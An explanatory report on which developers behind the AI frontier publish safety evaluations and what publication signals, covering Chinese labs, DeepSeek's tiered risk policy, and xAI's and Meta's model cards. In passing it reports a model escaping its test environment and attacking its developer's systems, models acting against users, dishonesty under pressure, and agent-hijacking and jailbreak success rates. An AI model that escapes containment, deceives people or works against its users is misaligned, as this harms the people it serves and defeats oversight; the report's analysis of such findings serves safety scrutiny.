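# Why AI developers behind the frontier publish safety evaluations, and what publication signals

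## Followers, safety evaluations and what gets published

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do harm, or how well its safeguards work. Testers may have a model attack a simulated company network to see how far it gets, or ask it questions that someone growing a dangerous virus would need answered. The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish long accounts of such tests for their main models. Some developers that trail them have started to publish results too.

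Developers behind the frontier have no obvious reason to publish safety evaluations, partly because testing costs money. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that a large company would spend $25 million to copy the work of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models. That is about a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model, though people at the labs told the blog's author that most of the burden would be complexity and staff. A leading developer can absorb $25 million, but the same sum would have taken almost a quarter of the 2025 revenue of Z.ai, a developer in Beijing. Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

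Publishing a safety evaluation also exposes a developer to scrutiny. A bad result invites press coverage and questions from regulators, and sceptics can find fault with even a good one. Most developers avoid this by publishing nothing. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis could match a published result to only 31 of 857 Chinese releases. Given the risks, it is harder to explain why some developers publish than why most don't.

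### How far behind a follower is

A follower is a developer that entered the field late, or whose best model comes out some months after a leader's model of similar ability. The lag is the number of months between the release of the follower's new model and that of the earliest leading model that did as well on the same tests.

Epoch AI, a research group, compares models using an index that merges many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one score. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scores slightly lower at 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scores higher at 153.5. This puts K2.6 about five months behind the frontier. That estimate is uncertain, because the margin of error on K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of the best models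 released in the same month.

Averages over many models are steadier. Two governments have also estimated the gap with the frontier. In the US, CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skill. Several of the estimates concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

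| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with US models, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models with best closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, across five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026), overall ability | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

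As of mid-2026, followers are roughly four to eight months behind the frontier. Developers tend to claim smaller gaps for their own models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI ran the model on a private software test that no developer could have trained on, and found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

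Whether the gap is closing depends on the skill. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so by that measure followers had gained ground. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking of front-end coding (the visible part of websites). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its title from that result. A week later the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached between 28 and 29. On 41 tasks that required turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20. Building web pages and breaking into networks are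 different skills, and the second matters more for a report about danger.

Later press estimates point in opposite directions. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave the gap in October as around 3 percent, a record low, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. A gap in scores does not convert neatly into a gap in time. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at 8 points and the leaders' gains at 14 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of seven months, but counting by release dates gives four, presumably because the leaders were improving faster than their usual trend.

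Which developers count as followers is open to argument. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 as state of the art when it launched the model in July 2025. It had a case, since Grok 4 scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. But o3 was already three months old, and OpenAI's GPT-5 passed both within weeks. A developer can therefore have the top score at launch and still be a follower when measured by time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, counting models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Meta and xAI as "frontier" alongside those of the three leaders. A developer's status can also change from one release to the next. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was only about two months behind.

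By the time a follower releases a model, a leader has usually published tests of a similarly capable one, so people already have some idea of what the new model could do. But the leader's results don't show how well the follower's own safeguards work. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in building software attacks, the model refused none of them, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

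### What developers publish

The fullest kind of publication is the model card, or system card, which a developer publishes about one model and which includes test results. Cards vary widely in detail. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared what eight developers had published about models from 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has twelve pages on biological risk, including human scores for comparison and the threshold scores that would rule a danger in or out. xAI's card for Grok 4 covers biology and chemistry on a single page, with scores on four existing benchmarks.

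A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. DeepSeek published one in early December 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the framework sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models. DeepSeek calls it a "systemic risk" policy, borrowing the European Union's legal term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

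A safety framework is only a promise until the developer publishes test results, and readers need the framework to know what consequences those results have. Google DeepMind published both for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's scores on tests of hacking skill crossed an early-warning line in the company's framework but did not reach the risk level above it, so readers can tell how the company interpreted the scores. xAI attached no risk classification to Grok 4's scores, so readers of its model card learn how the model did but not what score would have stopped the launch.

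In a commissioned evaluation, the developer pays an outside body to run the tests. The testers don't work for the developer, but it may still control what is published. Outside work can also appear in a developer's own card, as when OpenAI included tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio in its card for GPT-5. Government testers may not need the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, as anyone with the right equipment could have done. The results are public, but Z.ai did not publish them, and they are not evidence that it wanted to.

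Before a journal publishes a peer-reviewed paper, referees examine its methods. That takes months, and the model is often released long before the paper. But papers can include details that model cards omit. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out how the company had tested the model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own situation, but the Future of Life Institute found the details in a separate research paper.

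In the least informative disclosures, a developer states only that testing took place. Meta wrote that experts had checked whether its Llama 4 model could help attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but it gave no scope, methods or risk classification. A company risks almost nothing by publishing a statement like this, because it contains no details that outsiders could check or critics could use against the company.

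### Testing, publishing and acting on the results

Whether a developer ran safety tests, whether it published the results, and whether the results changed the release are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

A developer that publishes no safety results may still have tested its models. The Chinese companies in the SemiAnalysis count could have done so in private, as China Economic Review notes. A developer that omits results isn't always hiding bad ones, either. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, on its safeguards, or on agent hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions in an email or document so that a model working for someone else obeys them. When CAISI tried the publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, none succeeded. Z.ai could have reported a good result on hijacking, but either didn't test for it or saw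 no reason to publish it.

Publishing a result does not show that it affected the developer's decisions. A card that comes out on launch day may describe a test whose outcome nobody would have acted on. Better evidence would be a delay, a missing feature or new guardrails (filters and other protections that a developer runs around a model it hosts). A possible example is the M4 model of December 2026 from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The company said that M4 found ways to attack MiniMax's own systems during testing, and that it strengthened those systems in response. Ma reported that MiniMax also restricted some abilities in the public version and reserved them for a limited set of Chinese research institutions. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot know what it would have released had the tests gone differently.

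For open-weight models, it matters a great deal whether safety testing finishes before release. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and, as UK AISI points out, anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. A test that finishes a month after release can influence only the next model.

### The pattern the leaders set

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Anthropic published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By then, the leading developers had settled on publishing a standing policy and a system card for each major model, a practice that followers could copy.

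Major developers had a patchy record on safety testing. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four of them agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies, including followers, signed the voluntary pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models, to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below that level. They also promised clear responsibility inside the company and, in the UK government's words, "public transparency on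 their approaches to frontier AI safety". Each was to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Many of the sixteen signatories were followers, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. They pledged to be transparent about their approach, but that pledge did not require them to publish test scores for each model. Z.ai therefore did not clearly break that part of its 2024 commitments when it released GLM-5.2 two years later without publishing results on hacking or safeguards.

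### Five explanations

A follower might publish test results for several reasons. It may expect regulation and want to be ready for a law or to influence what the law requires. It may need to show evidence of safety if corporate customers, governments or investors ask for it before they commit money. The company, or the country behind it, may want foreign governments to treat it as a responsible developer. Publication could also help it recruit researchers who prefer to work where their colleagues take the risks seriously. Or its leaders may be sincerely worried about what their models could do and want others to know what they found.

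## What Chinese developers have published

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, an October 2026 report by SemiAnalysis, contains the broadest record of what Chinese developers publish. It counts 857 releases by nine companies from 2021 to 15 September 2026. China Economic Review lists the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

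SemiAnalysis counted a release only if it could tie a specific published result to that version of the model; a company's statement that it had tested the model was not enough. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the qualifying subjects as harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities.

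| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31, nine results were early, 16 were late, and six have no stated timing, presumably because SemiAnalysis couldn't date them. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, probably because their developers published something about safety that didn't clearly belong to one model.

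Among the late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Six weeks is a long delay for an open-weight model, because anyone who wanted a copy will have one by then. A delay of 349 days is longer than the gap between most followers and the frontier, so the developer had probably moved on to a newer model before it published the results.

Antipov reports that only four of the nine results available at launch described how safely the model behaved, and only three included anything on its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. At most three of the 857 releases therefore came with published evidence about the dangers that worry governments most. The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a real test of those abilities.

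Antipov calls reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the most noticeable gap, because 93% of them had no published results. But the share for all releases was slightly higher. The more capable models in the sample were no less likely than the rest to have published results, though one might have hoped they would be much more likely to.

Starting the count in 2021 also lowers the overall share, because hardly any developer anywhere published safety results for a language model that year. OpenAI didn't publish its GPT-4 system card until 2023. A count starting in 2024 would be a fairer test of whether Chinese developers had taken up the practice.

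### Start-ups and large firms

The start-ups in the count published results for 20 of their 317 releases (6.3%), and the large firms did so for 11 of 540 (2.0%). The start-ups' rate was about three times as high. They may be more open because fewer people know them and they have more trust to earn, but the rates alone don't establish this.

The figures can't support that conclusion, because developers divide their work into releases in different ways. Alibaba released its Qwen3 model in eight sizes in April 2025. A company that tests only the largest of eight versions and publishes the scores has a result for one release in eight, while a start-up that does the same work on a model with one version has a result for every release. Large firms also release many small or specialised models, such as those for translation or speech, that few people would think of testing for help with biological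 weapons.

Because the count misses private tests, a company that tested every model thoroughly and published nothing would score zero, below one that published a single weak result. Chinese rules already require some tests whose results go to regulators but not to the public, so companies have done at least some testing that they haven't published. The percentages therefore don't show which of the nine companies are most careful, and they are a poor guide even to which are most open. They also can't show whether Chinese developers publish less than followers elsewhere, since SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases.

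Still, 813 releases came without safety disclosures, too many for any change in the counting rule to suggest that developers disclose regularly. Developers published so few results on hacking or biology at launch that how variants are counted hardly affects that number.

### DeepSeek's results before its policy

Publication can be irregular within one company. DeepSeek published safety results when it released V3 in December 2024, but published none less than a month later when it released R1, the open-weight reasoning model that made it famous around the world.

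DeepSeek published results for R1 eight months later, in a Nature paper in September 2025. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the company's filters running. People who download R1's weights don't get those filters. The tests mostly measured whether R1 would give unsafe answers, including when users tried to trick it, and not how much it could add to an attacker's abilities.

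DeepSeek published the safety results partly because of Nature's review process. According to an accompanying editorial by the journal's editors, referees objected to the lack of information on safety testing, and DeepSeek added a section on it in response. DeepSeek deserves some credit for submitting to review, since hardly any large developer had done so with a major language model. But the episode is weaker evidence than it looks that DeepSeek wanted to publish safety results, because it may have mainly wanted a paper in Nature and added the section to get one.

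Peer review did not change what DeepSeek did at its next launches. According to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the company had documented no safety testing before it released the weights of V3.2 in late 2025. It also published no safety results when it launched the V4 family in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies, including DeepSeek.

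DeepSeek published less at launch as its models became more capable. Most of what outsiders knew about V4's dangers came from other people's tests.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a document on its "systemic risk" policy in the transparency centre of its website. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the document as a 12-page summary. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes the full policy as an internal framework for assessing the company's own models. The summary appeared about a week after the safety group Concordia AI published an assessment of a DeepSeek model. The assessment is unlikely to have prompted the policy, because a policy with its own committee and approval process probably took longer than a week to write.

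DeepSeek tests for four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological harm
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for instance because it copies or improves itself

In DeepSeek's view, the danger a model poses depends on its abilities, how it tends to behave, what resources it can reach and where it is running. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that is so inclined. DeepSeek therefore plans three types of evaluation, which 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists as tests of capability, tendency and how well the protections work.

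DeepSeek then decides separately whether to release each model's weights and whether to offer the model as a hosted service, through a website or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). Approval for the hosted service doesn't carry over to the weights, which is sensible because the company loses control of a model once people can download it.

For the same reason, DeepSeek has to switch off its own guardrails and test the model in all four risk areas before it releases any weights. This comes closer to testing what a downloader would get. But a downloader can also train the model further to stop it from refusing requests, and the test won't show what the model would do after that.

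DeepSeek uses the results to place the model in one of three tiers, separately for each risk area. The tiers depend on how the model compares with other developers' models at the time:

| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, reduce the risks, test without guardrails, consider a phased release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
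| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show through the same analysis that a documented safety margin remains, and get the committee's approval |

A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. For the kinds of red line, the company refers to a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote. If a model comes too close to a red line, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

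The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to 刘, they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires safety evaluations and releases to be handled by separate teams. That should help, since a team with a launch date to meet has a reason to want a low tier, but the committee's members are still company staff.

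### One model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, where a higher score means a greater ability to cause harm. These scores are only for illustration, since the real policy relies on expert judgement and has no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
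| Chemical and biological | 30 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 66 | 40 | 64 | L3 |

The model's average score is 51.5, well below the closed model's average of about 70, so an overall ranking would make it look like an ordinary release from a developer behind the frontier. But DeepSeek grades each area separately, and the score for loss of control alone triggers the strictest rule.

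DeepSeek might well approve the hosted version first, with filters and monitoring in place. To release the weights, it would have to show that the model remains some way short of the red line for loss of control. Suppose the committee decides the model is too close. DeepSeek retrains it, and its loss-of-control score falls from 66 to 50. The new score is between those of the open and closed models, so that area drops to L2. The committee can then approve the release once DeepSeek meets the L2 conditions for both loss of control and cyberattacks.

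Suppose that, while DeepSeek is retraining, another company releases an open-weight model that scores 62 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model still scores 60, but it is no longer as strong as the best open model, so its cyberattack tier falls from L2 to L1. DeepSeek then no longer has to analyse how close the model is to a cyberattack red line, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

### What the tiers can and can't prevent

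A reasonable argument for judging a model against those already available is that if attackers can download an equally capable model today, one more probably gives them little they didn't have. But when several developers reason this way, each release that is slightly better at hacking than the last raises the level below which everyone else can release without special review. Each step looks small, and nobody has to decide whether the total increase is acceptable. DeepSeek's red lines are meant to be a fixed limit, but the company checks them only for models in L2 or L3.

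The strictest tier may also apply rarely, at least for now. UK AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro several months behind the frontier on hacking, so a successor would have to close that gap to reach L3 in that area. But the frontier here means the best closed model that customers can use through an API, not any stronger models the leading companies keep to themselves, which makes L3 somewhat easier to reach.

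Once DeepSeek has released a model's weights, outsiders such as a government institute can check whether its tier looks right by running the same tests on it, the best open model and the best closed one. They won't be able to check the safety margin in the same way. DeepSeek has promised that future model cards will include a statement of which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model, but it hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis behind an L3 release. The statement could be detailed and useful, but it could also be as uninformative as Meta's remark that experts had looked at Llama 4.

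刘 doubts that companies will always keep self-imposed promises when safety gets in the way of business. DeepSeek's history gives some reason for this doubt, since it published safety results with V3 and then launched one major model after another without them. But the policy makes a future lapse much easier to see, because a release without safety information would now break a promise about model cards that DeepSeek had not made before December 2026.

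### Zhipu's more regular record

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published safety results more regularly than any other developer in the count. Its paper on GLM-130B, a 2022 model, included tests for bias and toxic language. Its papers on GLM-4 in 2024 and GLM-4.5 in 2025 reported scores on SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as mental health, privacy and illegal activities.

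These results are real disclosures, but they measure a fairly easy skill. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe option from a list. A model can do that well and still help a user who asks it to write an attack, and the benchmark doesn't measure how good that attack would be. Zhipu can therefore be the most regular publisher of safety results in China and still have released GLM-5.2 with no published results on hacking. The model refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks.

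Zhipu went further with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it released with a safety note later in 2026. Among the nine results available at launch, SemiAnalysis considered this note the closest to a test of cyber or biological capabilities, though most of the nine didn't cover those capabilities at all. Still, Zhipu had moved from testing whether its models give acceptable answers towards testing what they could help someone do.

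Zhipu published its earlier test scores without saying which results would stop a release, so readers had no such rule to compare them with. It had pledged in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but according to the LessWrong essay, none of the leading Chinese companies had done so by the time DeepSeek released V3.2, more than half a year after that deadline. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul pledge, has now published the results that would stop a release.

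Zhipu has also used outside testers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the company worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese government. CAICT also runs tests that any Chinese developer can enter. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. Entering these tests is an easier way for a developer to show some evidence of safety than writing a long model card, but the evidence is harder to interpret because companies that expect to do badly can stay out.

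### MiniMax's account of M4

MiniMax took a different approach with M4 by describing the model's dangerous capabilities. According to Ma, the company said that during testing M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and that nobody had publicly broken before. MiniMax also said that the model found and fixed serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, and that it combined several flaws to escape its closed environment and gain greater control over an outside machine.

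MiniMax's disclosure is far more alarming than a SafetyBench score, and more informative about hacking. Readers learn which abilities MiniMax found and can see why it held some back from the public version. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have also limited some models.

But the same list could also serve as advertising. A model that breaks encryption nobody else has broken is impressive as well as dangerous, so a company that wants to look as capable as the leaders has good reason to mention it. Outsiders would learn more from less flattering details, such as how often M4 failed at these tasks, how it responded to requests to misuse its abilities, and whether a determined user could get around the limits on the public version.

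## What followers in other countries have published

Followers outside China have published safety frameworks more readily than tests of what a particular model could help an attacker do. xAI's record is the most useful to study closely. The company released one major model without any safety results, but has since published model cards for it and several of its successors.

### Grok 4 without a card

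xAI signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024, which gave it until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. It published an eight-page draft that February. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that it then missed its own deadline for the final version.

On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a final framework or a model card. An earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in public posts that same week. Users also found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions.

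Researchers at two rival companies publicly objected when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the missing report "reckless". The leaders' own record had gaps too. OpenAI had published no card for GPT-4.1, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro well before its safety report. Still, Barak's complaint was specific, that nobody outside xAI could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received.

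Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not check his claim.

### The first card

xAI published a card and a final framework on 20 August, 42 days after the release. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers three subjects: whether the model helps people who ask for something harmful, whether it has bad tendencies such as lying, and what it could do for an attacker with its safeguards removed.

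The biology results were the most worrying. Grok 4 correctly answered at least 60% of the questions on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while human experts answered 22%. It also solved 43% of 40 hacking challenges without help. xAI added that unnamed outside testers had found the model weaker than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack.

With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests, and attempts to hijack it as an agent succeeded 2% of the time. It did worse on a test of honesty under pressure, where it contradicted what it otherwise gives as true on 43% of the questions.

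xAI responded to the biology and chemistry results by adding filters that block requests for help with such weapons. This is the sort of consequence that makes a test worth running. But xAI gave no date for switching the filters on, so readers can't tell whether the public had used Grok 4 without them for some of those six weeks. The scores also come from the versions that customers were using in August, which may have differed from the version xAI launched in July. Hendrycks may well have been right that the company tested before launch, but the card can't confirm it.

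xAI may have made the change because of the criticism, because of its existing obligations, or both. The card appeared about five weeks after the critics spoke up, but xAI was already due to publish a framework, and European Union rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August.

Eight days after publishing its new framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that, according to the company's own documents, the release violated the framework. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety practices, had spotted the violation. It could spot this only because xAI had published both its rule and its result, so a company that published neither would have avoided this coverage.

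### How long the later cards took

The next two cards came out on time. xAI dated them 19 September 2025 for Grok 4 Fast and 17 November for Grok 4.1, the days it released the models. By the end of the year, xAI (2025) had also replaced its framework with one it said complied with California's transparency law.

Grok 4.20 departed from the earlier pattern. It entered public beta on 17 February 2026, but its model card is dated 7 April, 49 days later. The gap was a week longer than for Grok 4. xAI may not have considered the beta a full release, but people could already use the model.

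SpaceX had bought xAI that February, and the company began operating as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company's next major model, Grok 4.5, launched on 8 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted that it came without a model card. The card is dated 14 July, six days after that launch date. The company's news page, which now opens with SpaceXAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), lists Grok 4.5 under 16 July, which would put the card two days before the launch.

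The card for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August 2026, the same day as the model, but the trade site Forkast complained that this model also had no card. Either its reporter missed the card, or xAI put it online after the date on its cover. The printed date is weaker evidence of when the card was published than a copy saved that day would be, and the same is true of the two cards from 2025.

### What the later cards test

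xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) repeats the tests from the Grok 4 card. This time xAI ran them before release, on a nearly final version of the model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) adds tests of whether the model can read figures in biology papers and plan the cloning of genes, and sets human scores beside most of the biology results. It also measures the filter for dangerous requests separately. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology, but 20% when the request included an attempt to trick it.

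xAI also used the Grok 4.1 card to correct a mistake. The company had described its test of harmful requests as covering six languages, but the results in its earlier cards came from the English prompts alone. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered up to 7% of the harmful requests, where the earlier cards had shown roughly zero. Few outsiders could have found this error, so xAI deserves credit for reporting it. The error also means that the near-perfect refusal scores for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast were never evidence about Chinese, Arabic or Russian.

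xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) goes furthest in looking for bad behaviour that nobody asked for. xAI ran an automated audit, in which one AI system invents detailed scenarios that put pressure on the model under test. Grok 4.20 worked against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. One such scenario involved an operator who was deliberately flooding a village. When the operator's own instructions encouraged misuse, though, Grok 4.20 went along in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI had also let outside evaluators look for deception and scheming in an early version, but it published neither their names nor their findings.

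SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives its "primary purpose" as detailing what the model can do. About nine of its 22 pages compare Grok with other models at coding, office work, AI research and search, a comparison the Grok 4 card did not include. The safety results come afterwards and are fairly broad, covering hacking, biology, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), child safety and self-harm. The company describes the biology scores as below the thresholds in its framework.

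A safety test can easily turn into a sales comparison, as one hacking result shows. The Grok 4.5 card ranks Grok first at reproducing known software flaws, with 80.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored zero because it refused to try. A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) used the rivals' scores from their own system cards, which report tests without safeguards. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1% and GPT-5.5 to 81.8%, which put GPT-5.5 ahead of Grok 4.5. The company could make this fairer comparison only because the leading developers had published their results.

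The Grok 4.6 card adds tests of attacks on real flaws in web applications and of jailbreaks spread over long conversations. It includes several results that got worse. On one set of jailbreaks, for example, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Five days after the card's date, xAI corrected the results of four tests, including those on self-harm and honesty. Outside evaluators, again unnamed, had tested a version without restrictions, and xAI reported that they agreed with its findings on hacking.

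### Tests that disappeared

xAI has changed its set of tests from card to card, and some tests vanished right after a bad result. Its measure of political bias runs from 0 (none) to 1. Grok 4 scored 0.36 and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79, a rise that xAI did not discuss, and the Grok 4.1 card has no such test. A similar measure came back for Grok 4.5 and was gone again for Grok 4.6.

The hijacking results followed the same pattern. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that its training had greatly improved the model's resistance to attack. The Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards omit both this test and the automated audit.

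Hijacking matters more for a model that works on its own, which is how xAI was selling Grok 4.5, so this was an odd time to stop reporting it. The reasons may be innocent, since tests go out of date and a company under new ownership may start over. But a developer that chooses new tests for each model can also leave out the ones it did badly on last time, and a reader who sees only the newest card won't notice.

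Changes in scoring can have a similar effect. The share of lies on the honesty test fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5. In between, xAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. That may be a better scoring method, but the two numbers don't show how much more honest the model became.

### Outside tests of Grok 4.6

xAI's clearest outside evidence came after launch. In xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on 1 September, the company presented tests of Grok 4.6 by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. LatchBio used 46 tasks that look like ordinary research but hide something dangerous, for instance in a mislabelled file. Grok 4.6 refused 59% of them and completed 65% of the routine tasks, and no other model in the comparison passed 50% on both.

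That was the best result in the comparison, but Grok still failed to refuse about four in ten disguised tasks. In xAI's own card, the same model refuses 100% of dangerous biology and chemistry questions. The two results don't contradict each other, since LatchBio went to great lengths to hide the danger. A careful attacker would do the same, so the lower refusal rate is probably the better guide to how Grok would respond to one.

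LatchBio also reported that the version of Grok 4.6 xAI was serving by then did much better than versions LatchBio had tested earlier. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so a card from launch day may describe a slightly different model from the one customers are using a few weeks later.

*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company announced that Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, had set two records for blocking malicious requests. One was on LatchBio's benchmark. The other was on HackerBench, which xAI built itself, so that score adds little outside evidence.

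### Meta's uneven record

Meta published detailed safety tests before it had a framework. In July 2024 it released the weights of Llama 3.1 with a long paper that included two experiments on people. In the first, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges with and without the model's help. In the second, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using Llama. Experts then scored the plans. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either experiment.

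Experiments like these are more informative than a multiple-choice test because they measure whether a model helps someone do something. But they are slow and expensive, and a small trial can easily miss a modest effect.

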